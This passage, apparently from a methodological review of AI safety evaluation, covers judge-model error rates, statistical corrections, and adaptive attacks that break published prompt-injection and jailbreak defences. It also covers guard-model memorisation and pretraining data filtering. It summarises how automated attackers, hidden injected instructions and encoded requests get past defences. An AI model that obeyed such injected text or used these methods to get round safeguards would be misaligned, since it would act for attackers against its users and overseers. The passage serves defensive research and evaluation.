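The first method flagged nothing, yet its accuracy was 78% because 257 of the 330 answers were failed attacks. Accuracy alone is not very informative when one kind of answer is much more common. A report must also identify its judge exactly, because different StrongREJECT judges can make different errors. In the table, the judge using StrongREJECT's instructions caught only about a quarter of the successful attacks, while the trained StrongREJECT judge in Schwinn and colleagues' study raised mostly false alarms.

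Huang and colleagues' own method was right on 97% of the answers. However, they wrote the criterion, labelled the answers by it and designed the method to apply it, so a test on another group's labels would be more convincing. The other methods were also designed to apply different criteria. Huang and colleagues count an incomplete set of harmful instructions as a failed attack, but Schwinn and colleagues could count it as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) likewise counts partial success as success.

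A judge validated on one question can still be unreliable on another. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), two reviewers checked a judge on 200 answers. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with the reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93 on whether the model had helped, deflected or refused. It was 0.56 and 0.50 on whether the answer was harmful, because the judge labelled too many answers harmful.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

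Using several judges shows how much a result depends on the choice of judge. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports its results under more than one judge because safety judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated. But taking a majority vote helps much less if the judges tend to be wrong about the same answers, just as agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence if they share a component.

Schwinn and colleagues found that automated judges are often wrong about the same answers. On several of the 100 requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. When three judges were all wrong about an answer, the fourth was also much less accurate than usual. In one case, accuracy fell from 54% to 17%.

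Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula used earlier for repeated prompts, with judges in place of wordings, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

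All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, less than one such case would have been expected. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. People often disagreed about these questions too, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

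*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The judges still shared errors when the model family, prompt style or training seed was changed. Both studies used general language tasks, so their exact numbers may not hold for safety judges.

### Correcting a reported rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true rate of harmful answers from the reported rate. Suppose the judge's sensitivity (true positive rate) is 85%, its false-positive rate is 12%, and 5% of a model's answers are truly harmful. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge catches about 42 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 114 of the 950 harmless ones. The observed rate, by the formula given earlier for the invented report, is 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.12, or about 15.7%, which is about three times the true rate.

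The same judge makes a very unsafe model look safer than it is. If 80% of the model's answers are harmful, the measured rate is 70.4%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and miss rates. For this judge, that is 12/(12 + 15), or 44%. The judge overstates harm below this point and understates it above.

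Rearranging the formula gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, (0.157 − 0.12)/(0.85 − 0.12) gives back the 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge is better than guessing, meaning that its sensitivity is higher than its false-positive rate. If the two are close, the corrected rate is almost useless. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false-positive rate of 50%, a one-percentage-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points, compared with 1.4 in the earlier example.

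The formula can also produce impossible values. If the judge with a 12% false-positive rate flags only 10% of the answers, the corrected rate is −2.7%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes this problem in medical testing. Impossible values can arise by chance in a small sample, or because the error rates do not apply to the new answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that when a judge reported a harm rate of 0%, the correction could not put any limit on the true rate without separate human labels.

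The error rates are also estimates. If the 12% false-positive rate was measured on 100 harmless answers, its margin of error is about 6.4 percentage points. With that uncertainty alone, an observed rate of 15.7% is consistent with any true rate from zero to about 13%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty and a method for deciding which kind of answer to label more of. When harm is rare, most of the labels should go to harmless answers, because the false-positive rate affects the result far more than the false-negative rate does.

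A more serious problem arises when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another. Fiedler (2026) tested this with biology exam questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, which made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

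Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, so its verdicts gave the formula little information. Another method, which starts from the human labels and gives a poor judge less weight, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

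A safety judge's accuracy also varies with the model it grades. In *MultiBreak* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini agreed especially poorly with human labellers on answers from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart for these two models.

Schwinn and colleagues used a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. This removes false alarms but does not add back missed harm. Precision also changes with the model, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge in the example has a precision of 27% when 5% of answers are harmful and 88% when half of them are. An evaluator who used the 88% figure for the safer model would remove far too few false alarms.

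### False successes from repeated tries

Many attacks try each request repeatedly and count it as a success if the judge flags any answer. Even a tiny false-positive rate can then ruin the result. Suppose that a model never gives harmful help, and the judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of its answers. Over 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

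An evaluator who tried 100 requests in this way would report about 63 successful attacks on a perfectly safe model. With 10,000 tries per request, almost every request would count as a success. Real tries are not fully independent, and if the false alarms cluster on a few confusing requests, fewer requests will be wrongly counted as successes.

Schwinn and colleagues compared attacks on Gemma 3 1B and found that Best-of-N had the highest raw success rate, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This ranking comes from one small model, and the correction may lower the rate too much when a request has several flagged answers. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right, independently of the others, then at least one of five is right about 70% of the time, and at least one of ten about 91%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to collect several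 flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to repeated sampling. In a human check of 400 flagged answers, false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single answers, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers.

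*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports how often repeating unchanged requests produced harmful help. The measured success rate was 100% when answers were checked only for refusal phrases, 50% when the model Qwen3 graded them, and 42% in an informal manual review. Most of the successes counted by the phrase check were therefore false, but repetition still worked on many requests.

Giving attacks unequal numbers of tries can distort a comparison between them even if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack had 392 tries per request, while GCG had one final answer. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same number of tries and have a person read the answers the judge flagged as harmful for each request until one proves harmful. For 100 requests with ten flagged answers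 each, the person would read at most 1,000 answers per attack. This would remove the false successes, but finding harmful answers that the judge missed would also require reading a sample of the answers it did not flag.

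## Published defences attacked again

Even a perfect judge can only count successes among the attacks an evaluator tries. Researchers who publish a defence often test it on a fixed set of attacks from earlier work and report that the attacks' success rate is near zero. Other researchers have since attacked some of these defences with methods chosen for each one, and usually succeeded far more often.

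Both results can be correct. Suppose a filter stops 99 of 100 known attack texts, so the attack success rate in a static test is 1%. An attacker who finds the one text that gets through can send it every time, which brings her success rate close to 100%. Even a defence that stops every known text may still fail, because an attacker can write something new, see how the system responds, and try again. If a defence stops 1,000 texts drawn at random from a large collection, it probably misses fewer than 0.3% of that collection, but this estimate applies only to texts in the collection.

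Most of the experiments below concern agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as an email account. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent act for her instead of the user. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Defences against both try to make the model refuse to do what the attacker wants.

### Twelve defences

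In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, chosen to cover four techniques. Three add wording to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a secret the attacker is not supposed to know. This was not a random sample, so the results do not give a failure rate for published defences in general. The team left out agents that plan their actions before reading any outside material, because injections would fail by design in most of the test cases.

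For each defence, the team picked the attack methods they thought most likely to work. In one common method, an AI model proposes an attack text, another scores how close it came to succeeding, and a program keeps the best texts and prompts for variations. The team also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The team checked successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker sometimes learns to raise its score without carrying out a successful attack.

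The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the twelve defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. On requests from HarmBench, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. These are the only two of the twelve defences that mainly target jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence about refusals of harmful requests in general.

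The table shows results for 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated workplaces. The adaptive attack had up to 800 tries per case. Judge error matters little here, because a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
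| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks which parts of the prompt the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks on these two defences succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while their own attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model on which static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the static attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The 1% was therefore mostly due to MetaSecAlign's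 training.

The 95% does not hold for every model either. On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 75% without it. With 80 cases, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, although the team ran the search only once per case and says results vary a lot between runs. This result doesn't fit their conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini's defences, but they did not test this.

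People did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with one run of a program, so it is weak evidence about how the average person would do. Among contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

### What an inherited attack set leaves out

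In the GPT-5 Mini results, AgentDojo's built-in attack never worked, even with no defence, although an adaptive attack worked in three quarters of cases. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Haiku 4.5, on which the built-in attack succeeded 0.3% of the time without a defence. Anyone who tested a new defence on either model with this attack would report an attack success rate near zero, even if the defence did nothing. Researchers who reuse an old attack set are therefore also relying on the assumption that it still threatens current models.

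An attack set can also leave out whole kinds of attack. If every attack in it reads like a command, a filter can pass by learning to recognise commands. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. Some users ask for one exact action, while others tell the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. In the open-ended tasks, an injection can look like ordinary data. On GPT-4o mini, their adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 17% of the fully specified tasks and 54% of the open-ended ones. A developer who inherits command-like attacks and mostly specific tasks would miss that weakness.

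In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of eight defences against injected instructions. The attack success rate exceeded 50% against every defence. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but at most 10% of the adapted ones. The study used 100 cases and two small open models, and the attacker had full access to both the model and the defence. Outsiders do not have that access to a commercial model, so the result shows how the defences fail under the conditions most favourable to an attacker.

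It is harder to say how much static tests understate the risk. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rates of the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each of seven defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average across the defences rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

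The two averages come from different test cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 because they are resource-intensive. They chose those 40 because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. On Qwen3-4B with no defence, the highest rate also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so the choice of cases and stronger attacks may explain about half of the 20-point rise. The increase varied greatly between defences. Prompt sandwiching went from 25.5% to 27.5%, which could easily be chance, while PIGuard went from 5.7% to 50%.

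The same paper introduces a defence, RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful of six adaptive attacks worked in three of 40 cases (7.5%), so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be as high as 20%. RETA's developers ran these attacks themselves. Ma and colleagues recall that in 2020, researchers broke thirteen defences for image-recognition systems, even though the developers of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks. A developer who tests her own defence may overlook the same weakness she missed when designing it, which is one reason cryptographers invite outsiders to attack their designs.

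### A filter that leaked nothing

Some defences do hold in adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on a chatbot whose instructions contained three secrets, such as an access code. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round and adapted its approach to the replies. After 25 rounds, most of the defences had leaked only small amounts. In longer runs, the defences that relied on wording in the prompt or on screening the user's messages all gave up secrets, the weakest in round 39 and the strongest in round 277.

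An output filter, ordinary code that blocked every reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, did not leak in any run. The researchers give the total as 15,000 attacks, although they also describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. They argue that such a filter is robust because persuasion does not work on it and it only has to recognise a few known strings. Filtering incoming messages is much harder, since an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways.

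But the leak score also looked for exact text from the instructions. The filter had already blocked almost any reply the score could have counted, so a result of zero was close to guaranteed. As Deep and colleagues acknowledge, an encoded or reworded secret could have passed through the filter without counting as a leak. The attacker also used this score to decide which messages to develop further, so with every score at zero, it had little to guide it towards such a leak.

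The study also found that several defences together worked better than any one of them, even without the output filter. That combination leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret came out in a form that the score could detect. Several authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

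The test covered one task, keeping short secrets, mostly on one model with its built-in safety filters switched off. The filter's main advantage is that a developer can list the secrets to block, such as three access codes. This would not carry over to refusing harmful requests, because nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon. A filter for harmful help has to classify text by its meaning, and an attacker can look for wording that it misclassifies.

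### How much effort an attack takes

One reply to these studies is that real attackers have limited time and money. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that an attacker weighs the time and money an attack requires against what she expects to gain, so a defence can succeed by making attacks require more of either. Cryptographers reason in the same way. Adrian and colleagues, for example, measured the security of a 1,024-bit prime by the work needed to break it, which they estimated at millions of core-years.

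Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They accept that a defence can rely on attacks needing too much computation, but only if the amount needed is beyond current technology. By that standard, a day's work for a group of graphics processors is not enough. Many of their attacks needed little computation anyway. For every combination of model and defence on AgentDojo, at least half of the successful searches took no more than 110 tries. For Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 14 tries.

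The attacker's budget and knowledge can still change a result greatly. Against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues reached a 71% success rate with up to 800 tries and access to the filter's confidence score. Ma and colleagues, who allowed six rounds of improvement and told the attacker only how often each text succeeded, reached 28% on GPT-4o mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models and tasks also differed, which could explain some of the gap. But *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared two budgets on the same defended text-ranking system, and the defence looked much more effective against the smaller one.

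Even the number of attempts can be ambiguous. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that its best attacks on GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time, but that an attack succeeded within four attempts in 30% of cases. If each attempt succeeded in 5% of cases, four attempts could succeed in at most 20%. The two figures must therefore count attempts differently, and a reader needs to know how before comparing either with another study.

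Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in computer operations instead, so that they can compare attacks that need very different amounts of computation. They calculate how many operations an attacker spends per request, on average, by the point where half of the requests have succeeded. For Qwen2.5 7B, this was about 400 trillion operations with a method that analyses the model's internal calculations, but only 23 trillion with ready-made disguises for the request. An attacker would choose the method that needs fewer operations, so security depends on the lower number.

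By that standard, extra safety training did little to protect another model, Qwen3-4B. It raised the computation needed for the most efficient attack the team tried from 21 to 25 trillion operations, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds. An automated judge decided which attacks had succeeded, so these figures also depend on its accuracy. They are upper limits, because someone may find an attack that needs fewer operations. Estimates for breaking primes are upper limits too, but mathematicians have looked for faster methods for decades, and nobody has studied attacks on language models for nearly as long.

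Running hundreds of tries on every request takes a lot of compute, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes using a small test to predict how many tries an attacker would need to reach, say, 90% success. The prediction assumes that the attacker keeps sampling in the same way, so it does not cover one who learns from each refusal.

An attacker can also reuse the same work against many victims, as with a shared prime. Hofer and colleagues found that injections developed on a group of tasks also worked on tasks the attacker had not seen. However, injections developed on two small open models did not work on GPT-5.

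A robustness claim that states the attacker's budget might read, with invented numbers: "An automated attacker that knew how the defence worked, but saw only the model's replies, got harmful help with 12 of 100 requests within 50 tries each, and with 31 within 800 tries each." The report would also state the attacking model, the cost, the date and the method of checking successes, and give the same attacker's results with the defence switched off. A company that closes accounts after 50 blocked requests could then rely on the first figure, provided attackers can't open new accounts.

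Some developers already publish part of this information. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 among the evaluations that reuse fixed prompts. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, states the budgets of the automated attacker and the human testers described earlier. These details help outsiders judge whether the tests resemble the attacks they worry about. Reports from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

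### Limiting what an agent can do

The defences that Nasr and colleagues left out are among the most promising. They restrict the agent's actions instead of trying to recognise injections. For example, an agent asked to summarise a user's email might be unable to send money, whatever the emails contain. Ma and colleagues tested four defences of this general kind. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of task in AgentDojo, including the open-ended ones where filters did badly. The fourth, CaMeL, was the most effective overall.

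These restrictions can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT reduced the share of these tasks that the agent completed from 70% to 46%, and CaMeL caused an even larger drop on most models. Progent and ROPE lowered the share by at most seven percentage points. However, the attacker had only six rounds, and some of the researchers who ran the tests also developed ROPE, so a longer attack by another team could produce different results. The results are still a good reason not to conclude from the twelve broken defences that every defence will fail.

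A successful re-attack shows that a particular defence does not resist attackers with a given budget. The original static result may still be accurate, since the defence may still stop every text in the old set. The new success rate also doesn't measure real-world harm, because AgentDojo's emails and accounts are simulated, and a jailbreak can count as a success even if the answer would be useless to a criminal. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. If most real attackers copy known texts, a filter that stops only those texts could prevent a lot of harm, but checking whether they do would require records of real attacks.

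## Tests of filters on prompts and training data

Guard models screen text in a running product, while training-data filters remove documents before training. Developers often sum up either kind of filter with one percentage, such as the share of harmful prompts it catches, but that percentage depends heavily on which prompts or documents they counted. For example, a guard model that has only memorised known attack texts will do well on a test made of those texts.

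### Guard models on old and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guard models had seen the published prompts in training, and suggests that Granite may be the better choice where new attacks are likely.

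With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. Qwen3Guard's fall of 57 points is too large to be due to chance, though Granite's smaller fall could be.

The two pools also contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were ordinary harmless messages, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard model that lets nearly everything through scores much better on the public pool. Young's totals allow a rough correction if we assume that each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on the public ones.

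| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 48% |

Llama Guard's apparent drop of 26 points almost disappears, because it missed most harmful prompts in both pools, but Qwen3Guard's drop remains. Granite's small gap is weak evidence that it works well, since a guard model that classified prompts at random would have no gap.

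Granite flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so got neither verdict, presumably because the program that sorted the outputs could not read them. In 11% of its responses, Granite answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A product that blocks every prompt without a clear verdict would have stopped about 87% of the harmful ones, compared with 50% if it let those prompts through.

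The new prompts were also subtler than most of the public ones, and many present the request as business or research. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. An honest employee might ask the same thing, so a guard model that allows it is not clearly wrong. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but a company may have trained its guard model on a different definition of harm.

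Across all ten models, the error rate was 57% on a public collection of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, so years of availability had not made those old prompts easy. Young accepts that the study can't prove memorisation. A better test would compare old and new prompts of the same style. If a guard model caught 91% of old plain requests and 88% of new plain ones, memorisation would explain about 3 points, and most of any larger drop on subtle prompts would be due to their difficulty. The study had only about 20 new prompts that were direct attacks or requests, too few for this comparison.

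### Guard-model tests from 2026

The closest replication, *GuardNet* (2026), reports an even larger drop. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, and 0.000 on 200 other prompts. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful items caught, and a score of zero means that the detector caught none. *GuardNet* attributes the difference to memorisation. But protectai-v2 seems to detect prompt injections, and a plain request for harmful help contains none. The 200 "unseen" prompts also come from JailbreakBench, which Young counted as public.

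*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that difficult inputs alone can cause large failures. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. When attackers encoded their requests, for example with a simple cipher, its F1 score was 30% on the final answers and 15% on the reasoning that came before them. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 35% and 39%. Its developers had tested it on many public benchmarks, which *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) says ensure "comprehensive and unbiased results".

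Harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones in most products, so PolyGuard's 9.1% false positive rate can mean many wrongly blocked prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million prompts PolyGuard would catch about 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and block about 91,000 harmless ones, or roughly 100 for each harmful one it stops.

A change of topic can also lower a score. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled 32,460 human-labelled items in 15 categories of harm for *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They found that a single guard model struggles to cover them all, because different threats need different boundaries between safe and unsafe. They consider it unclear whether current guard models work outside narrow tests. None of these studies separates the effects of memorisation, difficulty and topic, so nobody knows how much each contributed to Qwen3Guard's drop.

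### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training data

Guard models offer little protection when anyone can download a model, because users can run it without the guard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to make such models safer by keeping dangerous biology out of their training data. As a harmless stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a published set of multiple-choice questions, along with 24,453 research papers on the same topics. The full filter had three steps:

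1. An AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, read about 15,000 of the papers and listed specialised terms. After removing terms that were irrelevant or too common in general biology, the team had 6,178.
2. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the web documents passed without any further check.
3. A small classifier read the flagged documents in chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above a very low threshold.

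The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, or 8.4% of 410 million web documents and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The "weak" filter differed only in that final set, where it used the classifier to keep many flagged documents and removed 5.0%. Even running all three steps on all the data would have added less than 1% to the computation for training.

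### Questions a model can answer without the knowledge

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest of the four options gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three AI models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them the options without the question.

The team therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way, leaving 868. They ran a second test that did not show the model the options. For each of 1,076 suitable questions, they calculated how likely the model was to produce each of the four answers and counted the most likely one as its choice.

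| Model | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

The last column suggests that filtering removed all the knowledge the test could detect. In the middle column, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. That column may make filtering look less effective than it was, because the 868 questions still contain clues to the answers. The totals imply that the three models shown only the answer options would get 27% to 34% of these questions right, nearly as many as the filtered models got with the full question.

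Some of the 405 discarded questions may have tested real knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that a model can sometimes work out the missing question from the options and then answer it. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strong filter lowered the score on the shortcut questions by 24 points, which is hard to explain if answering them required no knowledge of biology.

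The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by giving the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one about 99,000 extra practice items. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

### What the filtered models withstood

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, or train it further, on documents of their choice. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP-Bio papers for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Safeguards of that second type usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid the suppression but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

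The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Adding a suppression method after training reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing toxic language or a willingness to help criminals, since neither depends on precise facts.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and their attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good fine-tuning data to be the harder thing to obtain, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues did much shorter fine-tuning runs on the released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They found that the filtered model's advantage could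 vanish or even reverse.

### How to count what a filter misses

Suppose a collection contains 10,000 documents on a dangerous topic. Keywords flag 9,000 of them, and a classifier removes 8,550 of those. The filter's catch rate is 95% if measured only on flagged documents, but 85.5% if measured on all 10,000. Of the 1,450 documents that remain in the training data, 1,000 never reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would leave them in.

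O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword list caught 98% of the target documents in a test. Most of those documents were research papers, or versions of them that an AI model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. About 1,000 were web documents, but the team had chosen them from documents the list had already flagged, so the list could not have missed any, and the published figures imply that it caught them all. The 98% is therefore evidence of how well the list catches research papers and their rewrites, but not of how well it catches ordinary web text.

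A later paper, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), reports that the "hazardous biology classifier" in *Deep Ignorance* has 44% precision at 98% recall (the share of target documents caught). It doesn't mention that these numbers are for the keyword list, or that the test set differed from the training data.

Evaluators could test the 98% figure by reading a random sample of unflagged documents. With the classifier set to an ordinary threshold, the full filter would have removed 0.94% of the web documents, or nearly 4 million. If the keywords had missed another 2% of all target documents, about 80,000 would be among the 375 million unflagged ones, or one in 4,800. To support the 98% figure, evaluators would have to read roughly 14,000 random unflagged documents and find no target document, which is far less work than training the models.

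The same figures show roughly how much harmless material the filter removed. The keywords flagged 8.4% of web documents, but the classifier at its ordinary threshold labeled only 0.94% as on target. By that count, about 89% of the documents the strong filter removed were harmless, compared with 56% of the flagged documents in the published test.

### Filters tested with their own classifier

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the web documents that a classifier rated most medical, up to 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to restore the largest model's performance on medical papers to the unfiltered level,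 compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Both amounts are small, and every method they tested failed within the amount of fine-tuning they allowed the attacker.

The same classifier selected the training data and determined which documents in the test counted as medical and which as general web text. Glarou and Jaggi warn that the two "may share blind spots". For example, the classifier might not recognise forum posts by patients as medical. The posts would stay in the training data, but the medical part of the test would contain no posts like them, so the test could not measure what the model had learned from them.

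The main result avoids this problem because it uses medical papers from another source, and the team also tested the models on medical exam questions. The estimate of how much filtering harms non-medical abilities is more doubtful. More than half of the removed documents were not medical, but the general web test used only documents the filter would keep. The largest filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one on that test but worse on biology questions from an outside source, a loss the general test did not detect.

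Two other studies have similar overlaps. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. They estimate that their largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. But they had cleaned the test text with the same labelling method they used to train the filter, which may have deleted the words the filter tends to miss and made the 7,000 figure too high. The filter still clearly worked, because the model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions written by others. Shilov and colleagues used the same article classifier to remove biology articles from a Wikipedia training set and to choose the biology articles for the test.

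*Deep Ignorance* has an overlap of this kind. The WMDP-Bio papers supplied the keywords, some of the classifier's training data and the text for the fine-tuning attack. Experts also wrote the test questions from papers in the same set. Dangerous knowledge missing from that set could pass through the filter without affecting the test score.

### Clean data and what the model learns

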